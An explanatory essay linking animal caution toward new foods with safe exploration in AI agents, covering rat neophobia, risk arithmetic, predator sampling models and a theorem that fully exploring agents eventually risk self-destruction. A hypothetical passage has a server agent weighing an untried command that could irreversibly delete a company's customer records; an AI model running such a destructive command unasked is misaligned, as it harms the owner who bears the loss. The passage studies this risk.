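# How animals explore new foods and options without fatal mistakes, and what AI agents can take from it

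## The problem of trying something that may be fatal

A wild rat that refuses an unfamiliar food may miss nourishment it needs, but eating the food may kill it, and rats cannot vomit up what they have swallowed. Rats usually compromise by tasting a little first. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016) describes how a rat stretches its neck towards the food, inspects it with its whiskers, sniffs it, takes a small sample and moves away. If no illness follows, it eats more.

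Artificial agents, computer programs that choose and carry out actions, face a version of the same problem. Computer scientists call the task safe exploration, which means trying actions in order to learn while keeping the chance of an irreversible error low. Animals have faced this problem for hundreds of millions of years, but engineers came to it only recently. For much of the history of machine learning, they could ignore it because their programs learned in settings where no mistake was permanent.

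### The omnivore's dilemma

In a 1976 paper on how rats, humans and other animals select their foods, the psychologist Paul Rozin named the animal side of this problem the omnivore's dilemma. As Pollan (2010) retells it in *Our National Eating Disorder*, an animal that can eat almost anything must work out which of the things around it will feed it and which will sicken or kill it. A koala doesn't face this problem because its genes fix its preference for whatever looks, smells and tastes like a eucalyptus leaf. Rats and humans have to use their senses, memory and experience to sort foods.

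*Brain evolution, the determinates of food choice, and the omnivore's dilemma* (2014) describes the conflict as one between neophilia, the search for new items to fill out a varied diet, and neophobia, the avoidance of items because they are unfamiliar. Neophilia has a practical basis. Rats on a diet that lacks thiamine (vitamin B1) will leave the familiar food for a new one, and an animal that eats a little of many things takes in less of any one toxin. A rat that refused every new food would avoid being quickly poisoned by one, but it would risk the slower dangers of malnutrition and of starvation when its usual food ran out.

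Rozin used the contrast with the koala to predict that generalists, which have to learn about foods, would be better at it than specialists. The evidence is mixed. *Food aversion learning in kangaroo rats* (Daly, Rauschenberger and Behrends, 1982) compared a species that eats many kinds of seed with a close relative that lives almost entirely on the salty leaves of desert shrubs. In some experiments the generalist learned faster to avoid a food that had come before illness, but in one replication there was no difference. Daly and colleagues also point out that most species fall somewhere between specialist and generalist.

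Wariness itself may follow the opposite pattern. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, which covers well over a hundred bird species, found that specialists were warier of novelty than generalists, perhaps because an animal that meets little variation responds to any change as a threat. Both findings can be true if generalists readily approach new things but eat them cautiously. Individuals in a generalist species also need not be adventurous. The University of Utah's *It's not easy eating green* (2025) reports on an eight-year survey of woodrats, North American rodents that eat toxic plants. Individuals in generalist populations appeared to keep to a consistent subset of plants, and generalists went on eating harmful creosote bush even when less toxic plants were available. The researchers suspect that adding a new food can be worse for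 the animal than continuing to eat a known poison.

### Exploring, exploiting and traps

In decision theory, an agent exploits when it takes the option that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it takes an option partly to learn from the result. A rat exploits when it goes back to the grain store and explores when it nibbles an unknown berry. The berry will probably be worse than grain. But if it is better, the rat can come back for more every day, and that gain would far outweigh one poor meal.

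The argument depends on the rat being able to come back. An irreversible error is a mistake after which the agent cannot recover its earlier options. A trap is a state that an agent can enter but not leave, such as death or the loss of data that has no backup. Later success can make up for an ordinary mistake, but a trap prevents that success. Rozin makes this point in a 1999 magazine profile by Nichols, saying that nothing is as positive as death is negative.

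A small risk of death becomes large when an animal takes it repeatedly. Suppose that one unfamiliar food in a hundred is lethal to a rat and the rest are mildly good for it. If a hundred rats each try one food, about ninety-nine of them benefit, so trying one may look worth the risk on average. But a single rat that tries a hundred such foods in a row survives with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. Mathematicians call this kind of process non-ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) defines it for artificial agents as one in which the average reward across infinitely many runs can differ from the average over time within a single run, and a rat has only one run.

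### Why trial and error assumes survival

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take. The agent acts, the environment returns a number that scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This works without anyone supplying the right answers, but it requires the agent to try things. One common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, makes the agent usually take the action it estimates to be best and occasionally take a random one. Another, optimism, treats untried actions as good until experience shows otherwise, so the agent tends to try them.

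Neither recipe would suit a rat surrounded by poison, because both rely on the agent surviving its bad choices, as it does in video games. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that an agent that loses an Atari game can always play it again, so it has no strong reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff may suffer fatal damage and learn nothing. Yet the standard algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them.

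The theory had the same gap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that an agent can recover from any error. Often the assumption is that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that real danger does not exist under that condition. Some measures of success also fail to reflect a disaster after it has happened. Asymptotic optimality, a standard goal in the theory, requires that an agent eventually do as well as possible from its current state. A trapped or dead agent meets this requirement because it has no better option.

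Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment, roughly any world that a computer could simulate, must keep trying everything forever. For anything the agent could cause, including its own destruction, it therefore either causes it eventually or permanently loses the ability to cause it. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, but the result holds without that assumption for every such agent known in 2020.

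Choosing more carefully does not solve the problem by itself. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. However intelligent the agent is, it cannot tell which is which until it has chosen. To choose safely, it needs prior knowledge of what is dangerous or help from someone who has that knowledge.

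Some of that prior knowledge can be built in. An exploration prior is what an agent expects of untried options, or tends to do about them, before it has evidence of its own. Optimism about untried actions is an exploration prior, and a bad one wherever traps exist. The rat's inborn wariness is also an exploration prior, and it spread because wary rats left more offspring. Nichols's profile describes deadly experiences as potent teachers for wild animals, which is true only indirectly, through this selection, because a rat that dies can't learn from its mistake.

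### A command the agent has never run

A software agent built on a language model might be looking after a small company's server when the disk fills up and the website stops working. A help page recommends a clean-up command that the agent has never run, which deletes every storage volume that no running program is using. If those volumes hold old temporary files, the command brings the site back in seconds. But if the database program crashed when the disk filled up, its volume now counts as unused, and the command will delete the only copy of the customer records. If the agent does nothing, the site stays down.

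The agent brings an exploration prior to this choice. The prior consists of what its model has learned from a great deal of text about servers, and any tendency its training and instructions have given it to ask first or to press on. Practice on a copy of the server, where engineers can undo every mistake, would improve this prior. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations its training did not contain, and that models often behave unpredictably in them.

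Unlike the rat, the agent is not harmed by its own mistake. If the command destroys the records, the company bears the loss, and someone can restart the agent a minute later in perfect working order. An animal's body roughly defines what counts as a fatal error, but the designers of an artificial agent have to write that definition themselves. If it covered only the agent's own survival, it would not protect the records.

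Both the rat and the server agent can break the problem into the same six steps:

1. Weigh the risk. This means asking how bad the worst result could be, how likely it is, and what refusing would cost. A starving rat has more reason to gamble than a well-fed one.
2. Decide whether to approach. The rat can stay away from the food, and the agent can leave the command alone and look for another way to free some space.
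3. Consult others. Rats can learn from what other rats have eaten. The agent can read the manual or ask the server's owner.
4. Take a small sample. For the rat this is a nibble. The agent might list what the command would delete, or run it on one volume that it has already copied.
5. Learn from the outcome. A rat that falls ill after eating may avoid that flavour from then on, often after a single illness (conditioned taste aversion). The agent needs some lasting record of what happened, since many agents begin each session with no memory of the last.
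6. Relax caution. A rat that stays well eats more. An agent that has run the command safely several times may stop asking, at least in circumstances like those it has already met.

A nibble is useful when a small dose does little harm. Some commands cannot be tried on a small scale first, so nearly all the safety has to come from the first three steps.

### The evidence, and the animals missing from it

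Researchers have studied these steps in several ways, each with limits. Laboratory experiments control what an animal has eaten before and what made it ill, but many use laboratory rats, and Modlinska and Stryjek stress how much these differ from wild rats in behaviour and physiology. In their own field study, they filmed a wild colony on a Polish farm. The rats behaved naturally but were unmarked, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Comparisons of species can link caution to diet, but related species also differ in other ways. For example, the two kangaroo rat species that Daly and colleagues compared also reacted differently to particular test foods, which made the result harder to interpret. Mathematical models show exactly what follows from their assumptions, but not whether any real animal or machine satisfies them. Tests of artificial agents are easy to repeat, but they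 usually take place in worlds much simpler than a barn or a company server.

Field evidence is also weak because observers rarely see the animals that died sampling. Studies of other deaths show how many observers can miss. In *Carcass Persistence and Detectability*, a two-year survey of animals killed by vehicles, the median carcass lasted one day on the road, and observers detected fewer than 10 percent. The recorded deaths understated the real number by a factor of two to ten. Poisoned animals may be harder to find, since a rat may die in its burrow rather than near a road where people are searching. *Biases in the Detection of Intentionally Poisoned Animals* warns that searches for poisoned wildlife can miss a substantial share of both the poisonings and the victims, while overstating the share of conspicuous species.

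Biologists call individuals that die before anyone measures them the "invisible fraction". *Detecting the “invisible fraction” bias in resurrection experiments* describes a field experiment by Mojica and Kelly on the wildflower *Mimulus guttatus*. Among the plants that survived to adulthood, a large-flowered line produced twice as much seed as a small-flowered one. But juvenile mortality in the large-flowered line was ten times as high. Earlier studies had included only mature plants, so they recorded the benefit of large flowers but missed the higher juvenile mortality.

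A biologist watching a rat colony has the same problem as those earlier botanists, because she sees only the rats that sampling has not yet killed. If the bolder rats die unseen, sampling looks safer than it is, and the survivors look careful whether they learned caution or merely outlived the others. Field workers can observe learned avoidance only of poisons weak enough to survive, because a poison that kills at the first taste leaves no animal to avoid the food afterwards. Mojica and Kelly accounted for unseen deaths by planting seedlings of known lines and counting the ones that died. Laboratory experiments and tests of artificial agents can do the same if whoever runs them also keeps the records of runs that ended early.

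## Working out how much risk a trial is worth

An animal that tries an unfamiliar food risks death for the chance to eat better afterwards. The highest risk worth taking depends on how much better it would eat, and can be found with a short calculation.

### The one-trial rule

Count everything a rat can expect to eat on its present diet, from today until it dies, as 1. An unfamiliar food kills the rat with probability *q*. Otherwise it raises the rat's intake by a fraction *g* for the rest of its life. A rat that refuses has a future worth 1. A rat that eats a full meal has a future worth 1 + *g* with probability 1 − *q*, and worth nothing with probability *q*. On average, eating is the better choice when

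(1 − *q*)(1 + *g*) > 1, or equivalently *q* < *g*/(1 + *g*).

A food that would raise intake by 10 percent therefore justifies a risk of death of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. A gain of 1 percent justifies a risk of just under 1 percent, and a doubling justifies up to 50 percent.

These limits look generous because the gain lasts a lifetime. If the food provides only one extra meal and the rat has a thousand meals ahead of it, *g* is 0.001 and the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. Biologists call a similar asymmetry the life-dinner principle, which Humphreys and Ruxton re-examine in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*. A predator that fails in a chase loses a meal, but its prey loses its life if caught, so natural selection may act more strongly on the prey. A rat that tries a strange berry also risks its life for a meal, and the risk is worthwhile only if many more meals will follow.

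Most harmless foods are also no better than what the rat already eats. If only one harmless food in ten would raise intake by 10 percent, and the rat can ignore the other nine after trying them, the average gain from a trial is 1 percent and the limit drops from 9 percent to about 1 percent. Natural selection also depends on the number of offspring rather than the amount eaten. If 10 percent more food produces only 4 percent more young, the 9 percent limit drops to 0.04/1.04, or just under 4 percent.

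Hunger raises the risk worth taking. Suppose a rat has an even chance of surviving without the new food, and the new food would save it if harmless. Refusing is now worth 0.5 instead of 1, so with the same 10 percent gain the rat should accept a risk of up to about 55 percent.

Under this rule, the risk of death a rat should accept does not depend on its age, because an old rat has less to gain from a better diet but also proportionally less life to lose. A young animal should accept a higher risk of illness than an old one, however, because an illness does about the same harm at any age, while a better diet benefits the young animal for longer. If an illness sets a rat back by *c* days' worth of food and the rat has *N* days left, eating is worth the risk when (1 − *q*)*gN* > *qc*, where *q* is the risk of illness. For a 10 percent gain and an illness that sets it back by two days' food,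 a rat with 10 days left should accept a risk of up to 33 percent, and a rat with 100 days left should accept up to 83 percent.

The server agent's choice follows the same arithmetic, with money in place of food. Suppose the clean-up command would save the company $1,000 in lost sales, and losing the customer records would cost it $1 million. Running the command pays on average only if the chance of destroying the records is below 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1 percent. The designers or the owner has to supply both dollar amounts.

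### How small risks add up

Even risks much smaller than the rat's one lethal food in a hundred become dangerous when repeated. An agent that takes 1,000 risks of 0.1 percent each has a 63 percent chance of disaster. In general, *n* trials with a risk of *q* each carry a total risk of 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To keep the total below 5 percent over 1,000 trials, an agent would have to keep the risk of each trial below about 1 in 19,500.

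This calculation assumes that each trial brings a separate risk. If a species of berry is either deadly or harmless, a rat that has safely eaten one full meal of it risks little by eating it another 999 times. The risk adds up when the rat keeps trying new foods, or the agent keeps running commands in unfamiliar circumstances.

An animal can follow the one-trial rule correctly at every step and still run a large risk of dying. Suppose each new food carries a 0.1 percent risk of death and adds 0.2 percent of a rat's original intake. The first trial is worth taking because the gain is twice the risk. As the diet improves, the same addition becomes a smaller fraction of the intake the rat would lose by dying. After about 500 trials its intake has doubled, so the next food would add only 0.1 percent of its current intake, and the rat should stop. The chance that it would have died by then is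 39 percent.

Natural selection can favour even a gamble like that. Many rats carry a gene that makes them try new foods, and each takes its own risk, so the survivors' extra offspring can outweigh the deaths. Someone with a single server has no others to make up for losing it, and may prefer a stricter measure than the average outcome, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

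### Where an estimate of danger comes from

The rule needs a value for *q*, which the rat does not know. Many biologists model animals as Bayesian, meaning that an animal starts with a probability for each possible state of the world (its prior) and revises it as evidence comes in (to its posterior). *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour* (McNamara, Green and Olsson, 2006) describes two sources for the prior, in answer to the usual objection that nobody can say where it comes from. The sources are the animal's own experience and its ancestry, since natural selection leaves behind animals that act as if they knew how common each danger was where their ancestors lived.

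An inherited prior can also prevent learning. If it gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence will raise that probability. McNamara, Green and Olsson imagine a species of squirrel whose ancestors met only owls. The squirrels inherit rules for dealing with owls, and one that finds itself among snakes may never learn the right response to them. They add that an animal may also be unable to learn that a place has no predators, so it will stay on guard there for life.

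Animals can do all this without algebra. In another of their examples, three-quarters of nuts take a squirrel one minute to crack on average and the rest take five. A squirrel starting on a nut can expect to need two minutes. After five minutes without success, it can expect to need nearly five more, because the nut is probably a hard one. To make the best decision about when to give up, the squirrel only has to learn that the longer it has worked on a nut, the more time it is likely to still need. It doesn't have to know that there are two kinds of nut. McNamara, Green and Olsson expect evolution to produce rules of thumb like this, which work well in the animal's usual surroundings and may fail badly in a laboratory.

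Evidence about lethal dangers is hard to get. Welton, McNamara and Houston argued in 2003 that an animal's survival is itself evidence, so the longer it has lived, the lower its estimate of the danger around it should be.

Suppose half the ponds where a fish might hatch are safe, and predators in the other half kill 1 percent of the fish each day. A newly hatched fish has a 50 percent chance of being in a dangerous pond. After 100 days, every fish in the safe ponds is still alive, but only 37 percent of those in the dangerous ponds are. A fish that is still alive therefore has a 27 percent chance of being in a dangerous pond. After 300 days, that chance is about 5 percent.

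The fish's reasoning is sound if its prior is right. But survival can only lower its estimate of the risk, because any fish with reason to raise the estimate is dead. If predators have recently spread to most of the ponds, the inherited figure of 50 percent is too low, and each day of survival lowers it further. Survival is also evidence only about risks the animal has taken. A rat that has lived for 300 days without tasting a particular kind of red berry has learned nothing about whether it is poisonous.

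McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) show in *It is optimal to be optimistic about survival* that an animal unsure of its mortality risk should act as if the risk were lower than the average for its species, which seems to favour boldness. For example, if a fish is equally likely to face a daily risk of death of 1 percent or 3 percent, the average risk is 2 percent. Its expected lifespan is 100 days in the first case and 33 in the second. The average of the two is 67 days, which is the expected lifespan of a fish facing a daily risk of 1.5 percent. The lower risk counts for more because the fish's plans for the future matter most if it lives long enough to carry them out.

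This optimism applies to a background danger that the animal cannot escape. It gives a rat no reason to discount the danger of a berry it could leave alone. For a single trial, only the average risk matters, so a food that is equally likely to carry no risk or a 10 percent risk is as bad a bet as one that is certain to carry a 5 percent risk.

### Sampling prey as a gamble

In 2011 the ecologist Tom Sherratt treated a predator's decision about unfamiliar prey as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler can learn a machine's odds only by paying to play it. Similarly, a bird that attacks a strange beetle gets either a meal or a nasty experience, and either way it learns something it can use when it meets the next beetle.

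Suppose the bird thinks there is a 60 percent chance that all beetles of this kind are edible and a 40 percent chance that all of them are foul. Attacking an edible beetle is worth 1 and attacking a foul one is worth −3. If the bird will never meet another, attacking is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should leave the beetle alone. If it expects to meet ten in all, it also learns from the first attack whether to eat the other nine. The 60 percent chance of nine more good meals adds 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, which brings the average to 4.8, so the bird should attack.

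The full models are harder to solve because prey that look alike may differ, so a predator can't judge them all from one taste. Modellers use dynamic programming, working out the best choice at the last encounter and then moving backwards one encounter at a time. As Hämäläinen and Thorogood (2020) explain in *The signal detection problem of aposematic prey revisited*, this approach could account for the odd finding that predators eat a larger number of distasteful prey before giving up on them when those prey are common. Information about a common prey is more valuable, so the predator should be willing to eat more of them to get it.

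A predator following the optimal strategy samples a variable number of each distasteful kind of prey, and under some conditions it samples none. The naturalist Fritz Müller's older theory of mimicry assumed that predators attack a fixed number of each kind while learning to avoid it, but Aubier and Sherratt (2015) note in *Diversity in Müllerian mimicry* that experiments have not supported that assumption. According to the Fields Institute's summary *Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals*, the bandit approach can also explain why younger animals, which have more opportunities ahead to use what they learn, are usually readier to approach novel objects. By the arithmetic of the one-trial rule, that explanation works for prey that taste bad or cause illness, but not for prey that kill.

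Real birds need several bad meals to learn what to avoid. Hämäläinen and Thorogood combined three experiments on 79 wild-caught great tits. The birds searched small paper packets for pieces of almond. Packets marked with a cross held edible almonds, and packets marked with a square held almonds soaked in bitter quinine. A bird's choices did not improve from one trial to the next until it had eaten about eight bitter almonds, although the data are compatible with anywhere from about two to twelve. Eating more than about 20 made no further measurable difference.

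Quinine does a great tit little harm, so the bird can attack eight bad prey while it learns to choose better. If each bad prey killed one attacker in ten, eight attacks would kill 57 percent of the birds before they had learned. The experiments do not test the prediction about common prey, because the two kinds of packet were always equally numerous.

Sherratt and David Kikuchi later modelled how a predator should behave when learning about prey is risky. The predator had to learn which features of a prey animal's appearance went with danger, weighing the immediate risk of each attack against its value for later ones. When learning about prey of distinct appearance was risky, the best strategy was either to lump different-looking prey into one category or to refuse to sample at all. Refusal was best when the prey were also very rare. Biologists would record such a refusal as neophobia, but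 in the model it occurs because the expected harm from learning outweighs any benefit the predator could later gain.

Such a predator never finds out which of the prey it refuses are harmless. If predators leave rare and unfamiliar animals alone, a species gains less by evolving to resemble one that predators already avoid, and the model suggests that several different appearances can persist side by side.

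### How long to wait before approaching

An animal can detect some dangers by watching for long enough. A coiled shape on the ground may be a snake or a fallen branch, and the longer it goes without striking, the more likely it is to be a branch. *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object* (Sherratt, Dewan and Skelhorn, 2023) presents a Bayesian model based on this idea. The observer's estimate of the probability that the object is dangerous falls for as long as nothing happens. The best time to approach is when the expected benefit of doing so overtakes the expected harm.

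A simple version can use the numbers from the one-trial rule. Suppose a bird thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an object is a predator. A predator that has not yet struck has a 5 percent chance of striking each second, which is called its hazard. The bird can watch safely from a distance, but approaching a predator would be fatal. If the object is harmless, the bird will eat 10 percent better from then on, so it should approach once the risk falls below about 9 percent. The risk falls that far after 18 seconds of watching without a strike. If the bird began with a 50 percent estimate, it should wait 45 seconds.

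Watching does not work for dangers that do not act. A poisonous mushroom never strikes, so watching it for an hour does not change the bird's estimate of the risk. The server agent's untried command is more like the mushroom than the snake, because it does nothing until the agent runs it.

Sherratt and colleagues fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment by Skelhorn's group on domestic chicks that had never met a snake or a caterpillar. According to *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object*, the researchers gave each chick edible pastry caterpillars of one type. The caterpillars either had eyespots like those of snake-mimicking caterpillars or had none, and their posture was either resting or defensive and snake-like. They tested nine chicks with each of the four combinations and timed how long each chick took to attack in four trials over two days.

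The model explains why chicks wait longer before attacking some types of caterpillar than others, and why they attack sooner over repeated trials. To explain both, it has to include how dangerous a chick expects the object to be and how certain the chick is of that. Two chicks might both start by estimating the danger at 50 percent, one as weakly as if its belief rested on two past encounters and the other as firmly as if it rested on twenty. After three harmless encounters, the first chick's estimate drops to 20 percent, but the second's drops only to 43 percent. Sherratt and colleagues use this difference to explain why animals get used to weak warning signals faster than to strong ones.

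Since the chicks had no experience of snakes, any such belief must have come from their ancestry or from more general wariness. A simpler rule, such as a fear that fades at a different rate for each signal, might produce similar times, so the fit does not show that chicks calculate probabilities. The sample was also small, with nine birds per group.

### Why optimism pays in some models

Overestimating an unknown place can be the best policy when mistakes there do little harm. Berger-Tal and Avgar (2012), in *The Glass is Half-Full*, simulated animals feeding in a landscape of food patches that they emptied as they ate. Each animal left its patch when the food there fell too far below what it expected to find elsewhere. Optimists, which overestimated the landscape, therefore left sooner and saw more patches than pessimists, which underestimated it.

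The true average was 100 units of food per patch, and the animals began with estimates between 25 and 175. Among animals that could learn but could not remember where they had been, those that started with the true value did best. Optimists corrected their mistake much faster than pessimists. The most extreme optimists had the lowest intake at first but caught up quickly, while the most extreme pessimists stayed below the best rate for far longer because they rarely went anywhere that would have changed their estimate.

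When animals could also remember good patches and return to them, optimism beat an accurate estimate, but only if they fed long enough to use what they found. Animals that needed to eat 10,000 units did best as optimists, however strong their optimism was. For those that needed only 100 units, an accurate estimate was best.

*Trust your gut* (2018), a model of foragers in a changing environment, reports that always assuming food is plentiful performs very poorly. The two results are compatible, because the optimists in the 2018 model never revised their assumption. In Berger-Tal and Avgar's simulation, extreme optimists that could not learn also kept exploring, to their great disadvantage.

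Unlike the models of dangerous prey, Berger-Tal and Avgar's work assumed that no animal could die. They measured success by how fast an animal ate, and an animal that explored lost only the food it could have eaten in the meantime. If each new patch carried a 1 percent chance of death, an animal that visited 50 more patches than its neighbour would have only a 61 percent chance of surviving them. To come out ahead on average, it would then have to eat about 65 percent more than the neighbour for the rest of its life.

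Berger-Tal and Avgar consider the risk of meeting a predator while travelling. They argue that such risks would act like longer distances between patches and would not change their conclusions, provided that the risks rise in proportion to travelling time and the animal is fully aware of them. An animal facing an unknown poison does not meet the second condition. An animal that overestimates the food supply in a patch will go there and correct its mistake. An animal that wrongly expects a food to be safe will also try it, but if the food kills it, it cannot use what it learned. An animal that is too pessimistic about either doesn't investigate, so it never corrects its mistake and misses the benefit.

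### An agent that has to try everything

Computer scientists also have reasons to want an agent that never gives up on an option too early. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of its position is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best value achievable from its current position and the value it actually achieves shrinks to zero with probability 1. A weaker standard requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

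Some agents meet the strong standard, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which looks only a limited distance into the future. The more Inq expects to learn from an exploratory expedition, the more likely it is to start one. Simpler methods do not meet the standard. For example, an agent that takes random actions less and less often may miss a feature of the world that appears at longer and longer intervals.

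Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. They assume that near-maximal rewards never last forever, and call this the No Heaven assumption. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its overall value does not approach 1.

The proof rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not rule it out. An agent that is certain to become optimal everywhere cannot leave such a question alone, for the following reason:

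1. Suppose that the agent keeps finding itself on a rooftop, has jumped ten times, and will never jump again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one up to the eleventh jump. In that world, the eleventh jump brings the maximum reward forever.
3. As long as the agent does not jump, both worlds give it exactly the same observations, so it behaves in the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the agent therefore passes up a perfect future every time it stands on the roof. By the No Heaven assumption, what it gets by staying put remains worse than that, so the gap between its value and the best value never closes.
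5. The second world is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it. The agent must therefore jump again.

The same argument works after eleven jumps, or a million. It also works for any plan that a computer could follow for a fixed number of steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent has to carry out every such plan infinitely often.

The rest of the proof shows how the risk accumulates. Suppose a plan has at least a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, and the opportunity to try it keeps returning. The agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. As the attempts continue, the chance of survival goes to zero. The agent avoids destruction only if, after some point, no recognisable situation gives it even a small fixed chance of causing its own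 destruction. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. For agents that meet only the weaker standard, they prove that either the agent is destroyed or the opportunities for destruction stop recurring at any steady rate.

The proof doesn't depend on how destruction is defined. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are zero, that a given person shown the agent's history would judge the agent destroyed, or that a company's customer records are deleted.

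How alarming the result is depends partly on what "incapacitated" means. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world could be left with no way to bring about its own destruction only if it lost a great deal of ability. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm. They concede that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. The argument is also weaker for narrower events. If the owner of the server keeps a backup that the agent cannot reach, the agent cannot permanently delete the records but can still do nearly all of its work.

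### A Bayesian agent that explores early and then stops

An agent can treat every computable world as possible and still avoid this fate if it weighs the value of exploring against what it could lose. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gives every computable world some prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It isn't guaranteed to become optimal in all of these worlds, and it may permanently stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions.

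The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to the reward being 1 from the start. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting times, with less for each successive one. Each reward counts for 90 percent as much as the one before it.

An agent that always takes the safe action has a value of 0.5. If it tries the uncertain action once at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 and keeping it forever. Otherwise it loses one reward and goes back to the safe action, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

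Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103, or about 99 percent. Another attempt is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5 and remains so at every later step, so the agent never explores again.

If the uncertain action starts giving rewards at step 5,000, this agent will keep collecting half of what it could have had and never find out. It is not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. The agent stops trying even though a failed attempt loses it only one reward. If failure at the first step were fatal, trying would be worth only 0.25, and the agent should never begin. The one-trial rule gives the same answer, because doubling the reward justifies at most a 50 percent risk of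 death, and the risk here is 75 percent.

### Agents the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns agents with a guarantee that covers every computable environment, including worlds in which the eleventh jump from a roof leads to paradise. If designers require good performance only in a narrower set of worlds that excludes these, a step in the proof no longer holds. Giving such worlds a prior of zero keeps the agent off the roof, although a zero prior is also what leaves the squirrel helpless among snakes. Designers have to choose the exclusions well, because an agent will never find a real benefit it has ruled out and may walk into a real danger it has ruled out.

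An informative prior can protect an agent without ruling anything out. An agent that maximises expected reward will stay on the roof if it assigns a probability of one in a trillion to paradise and close to one to a broken neck. Cohen and colleagues claim too much when they write that their results apply to any agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. As their own discussion of AIXI shows, AIXI excludes none of those environments, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't guaranteed to be optimal in all of them.

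The proof also doesn't show how soon an agent will fall into a trap. "With probability 1" describes an agent that runs forever, and an agent that works for a month may stop long before that happens. Agents like Inq also explore less as they learn more, so their risk per step may become very small. But an agent isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't cover it. Cohen and colleagues point out that agents designed to keep their total losses low in worlds without traps are already known to fall into traps in worlds that have them.

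They conclude that researchers on safe exploration need a different goal, because a careful agent should not pursue eventual optimality in every environment. Their proposed agent, Mentee, aims only to do at least as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf.

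## Inborn wariness of new foods and objects

A rat that finds an unfamiliar berry has inherited some caution, and dangers it has already met may have made it more cautious. Neophobia, the wariness of new things, is the broadest kind of inherited caution because it can protect an animal from things its ancestors never met. Other kinds respond to one particular sign of danger, such as a bitter taste.

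### How researchers measure neophobia

In the usual test, researchers put a strange object beside something the animal wants, normally food, and time how long the animal takes to approach. They repeat the test without the object and subtract the second time from the first. A sparrow that takes 40 seconds to reach its dish normally, and 400 seconds when a plastic egg lies in it, would score 360. To test fear of a new food, researchers may instead weigh how much the animal eats, or count how often it approaches the food and leaves without taking any.

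Both kinds of test depend on appetite as well as fear. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, warn that a strong enough desire for food can override fear, so a short delay may come from a bold animal or a very hungry one. They also question what counts as new. Someone might hesitate to approach a three-headed dragon because it looks dangerous, as well as because it is unfamiliar. Dorfman and colleagues argue that an animal never perceives anything as completely new. Its brain compares each thing with remembered and inborn dangers, and the animal is afraid if the resemblance is close enough. If they are right, apparent fear of novelty is partly fear of dangers the animal already recognizes.

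An animal that fears one kind of novelty may be calm about another. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, tested 26 wild-caught house sparrows after an overnight fast. In one week they put odd objects, such as a Lego arch, on or around each bird's food dish. In another they moved the dish into an unfamiliar adjoining cage that the bird could enter. Both changes made the sparrows slower to feed. But a bird's delay over objects did not predict its delay over the new cage, and the strongest correlation between a measure from one test and a measure from the other was 0.33. A sample of 26 could miss a weak correlation, but a result about fear of objects does not automatically apply to fear of places or foods.

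### Wild rats and laboratory rats

In the 1950s the zoologist S. A. Barnett put new objects near the food of wild and laboratory rats and recorded how much they ate. The wild rats avoided the changed feeding place and ate less, while the laboratory rats were mostly unaffected.

Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula (2012), in *Species Specific Behavioural Patterns (Digging and Swimming) and Reaction to Novel Objects*, obtained a similar result with traps. They compared six Wistar rats, a common white laboratory strain, with six rats one or two generations removed from the wild. All twelve had grown up in captivity, so none had learned about traps outdoors. Each rat lived alone in a tank of soil for a week before the researchers added a live trap baited with cheese and ordinary feed.

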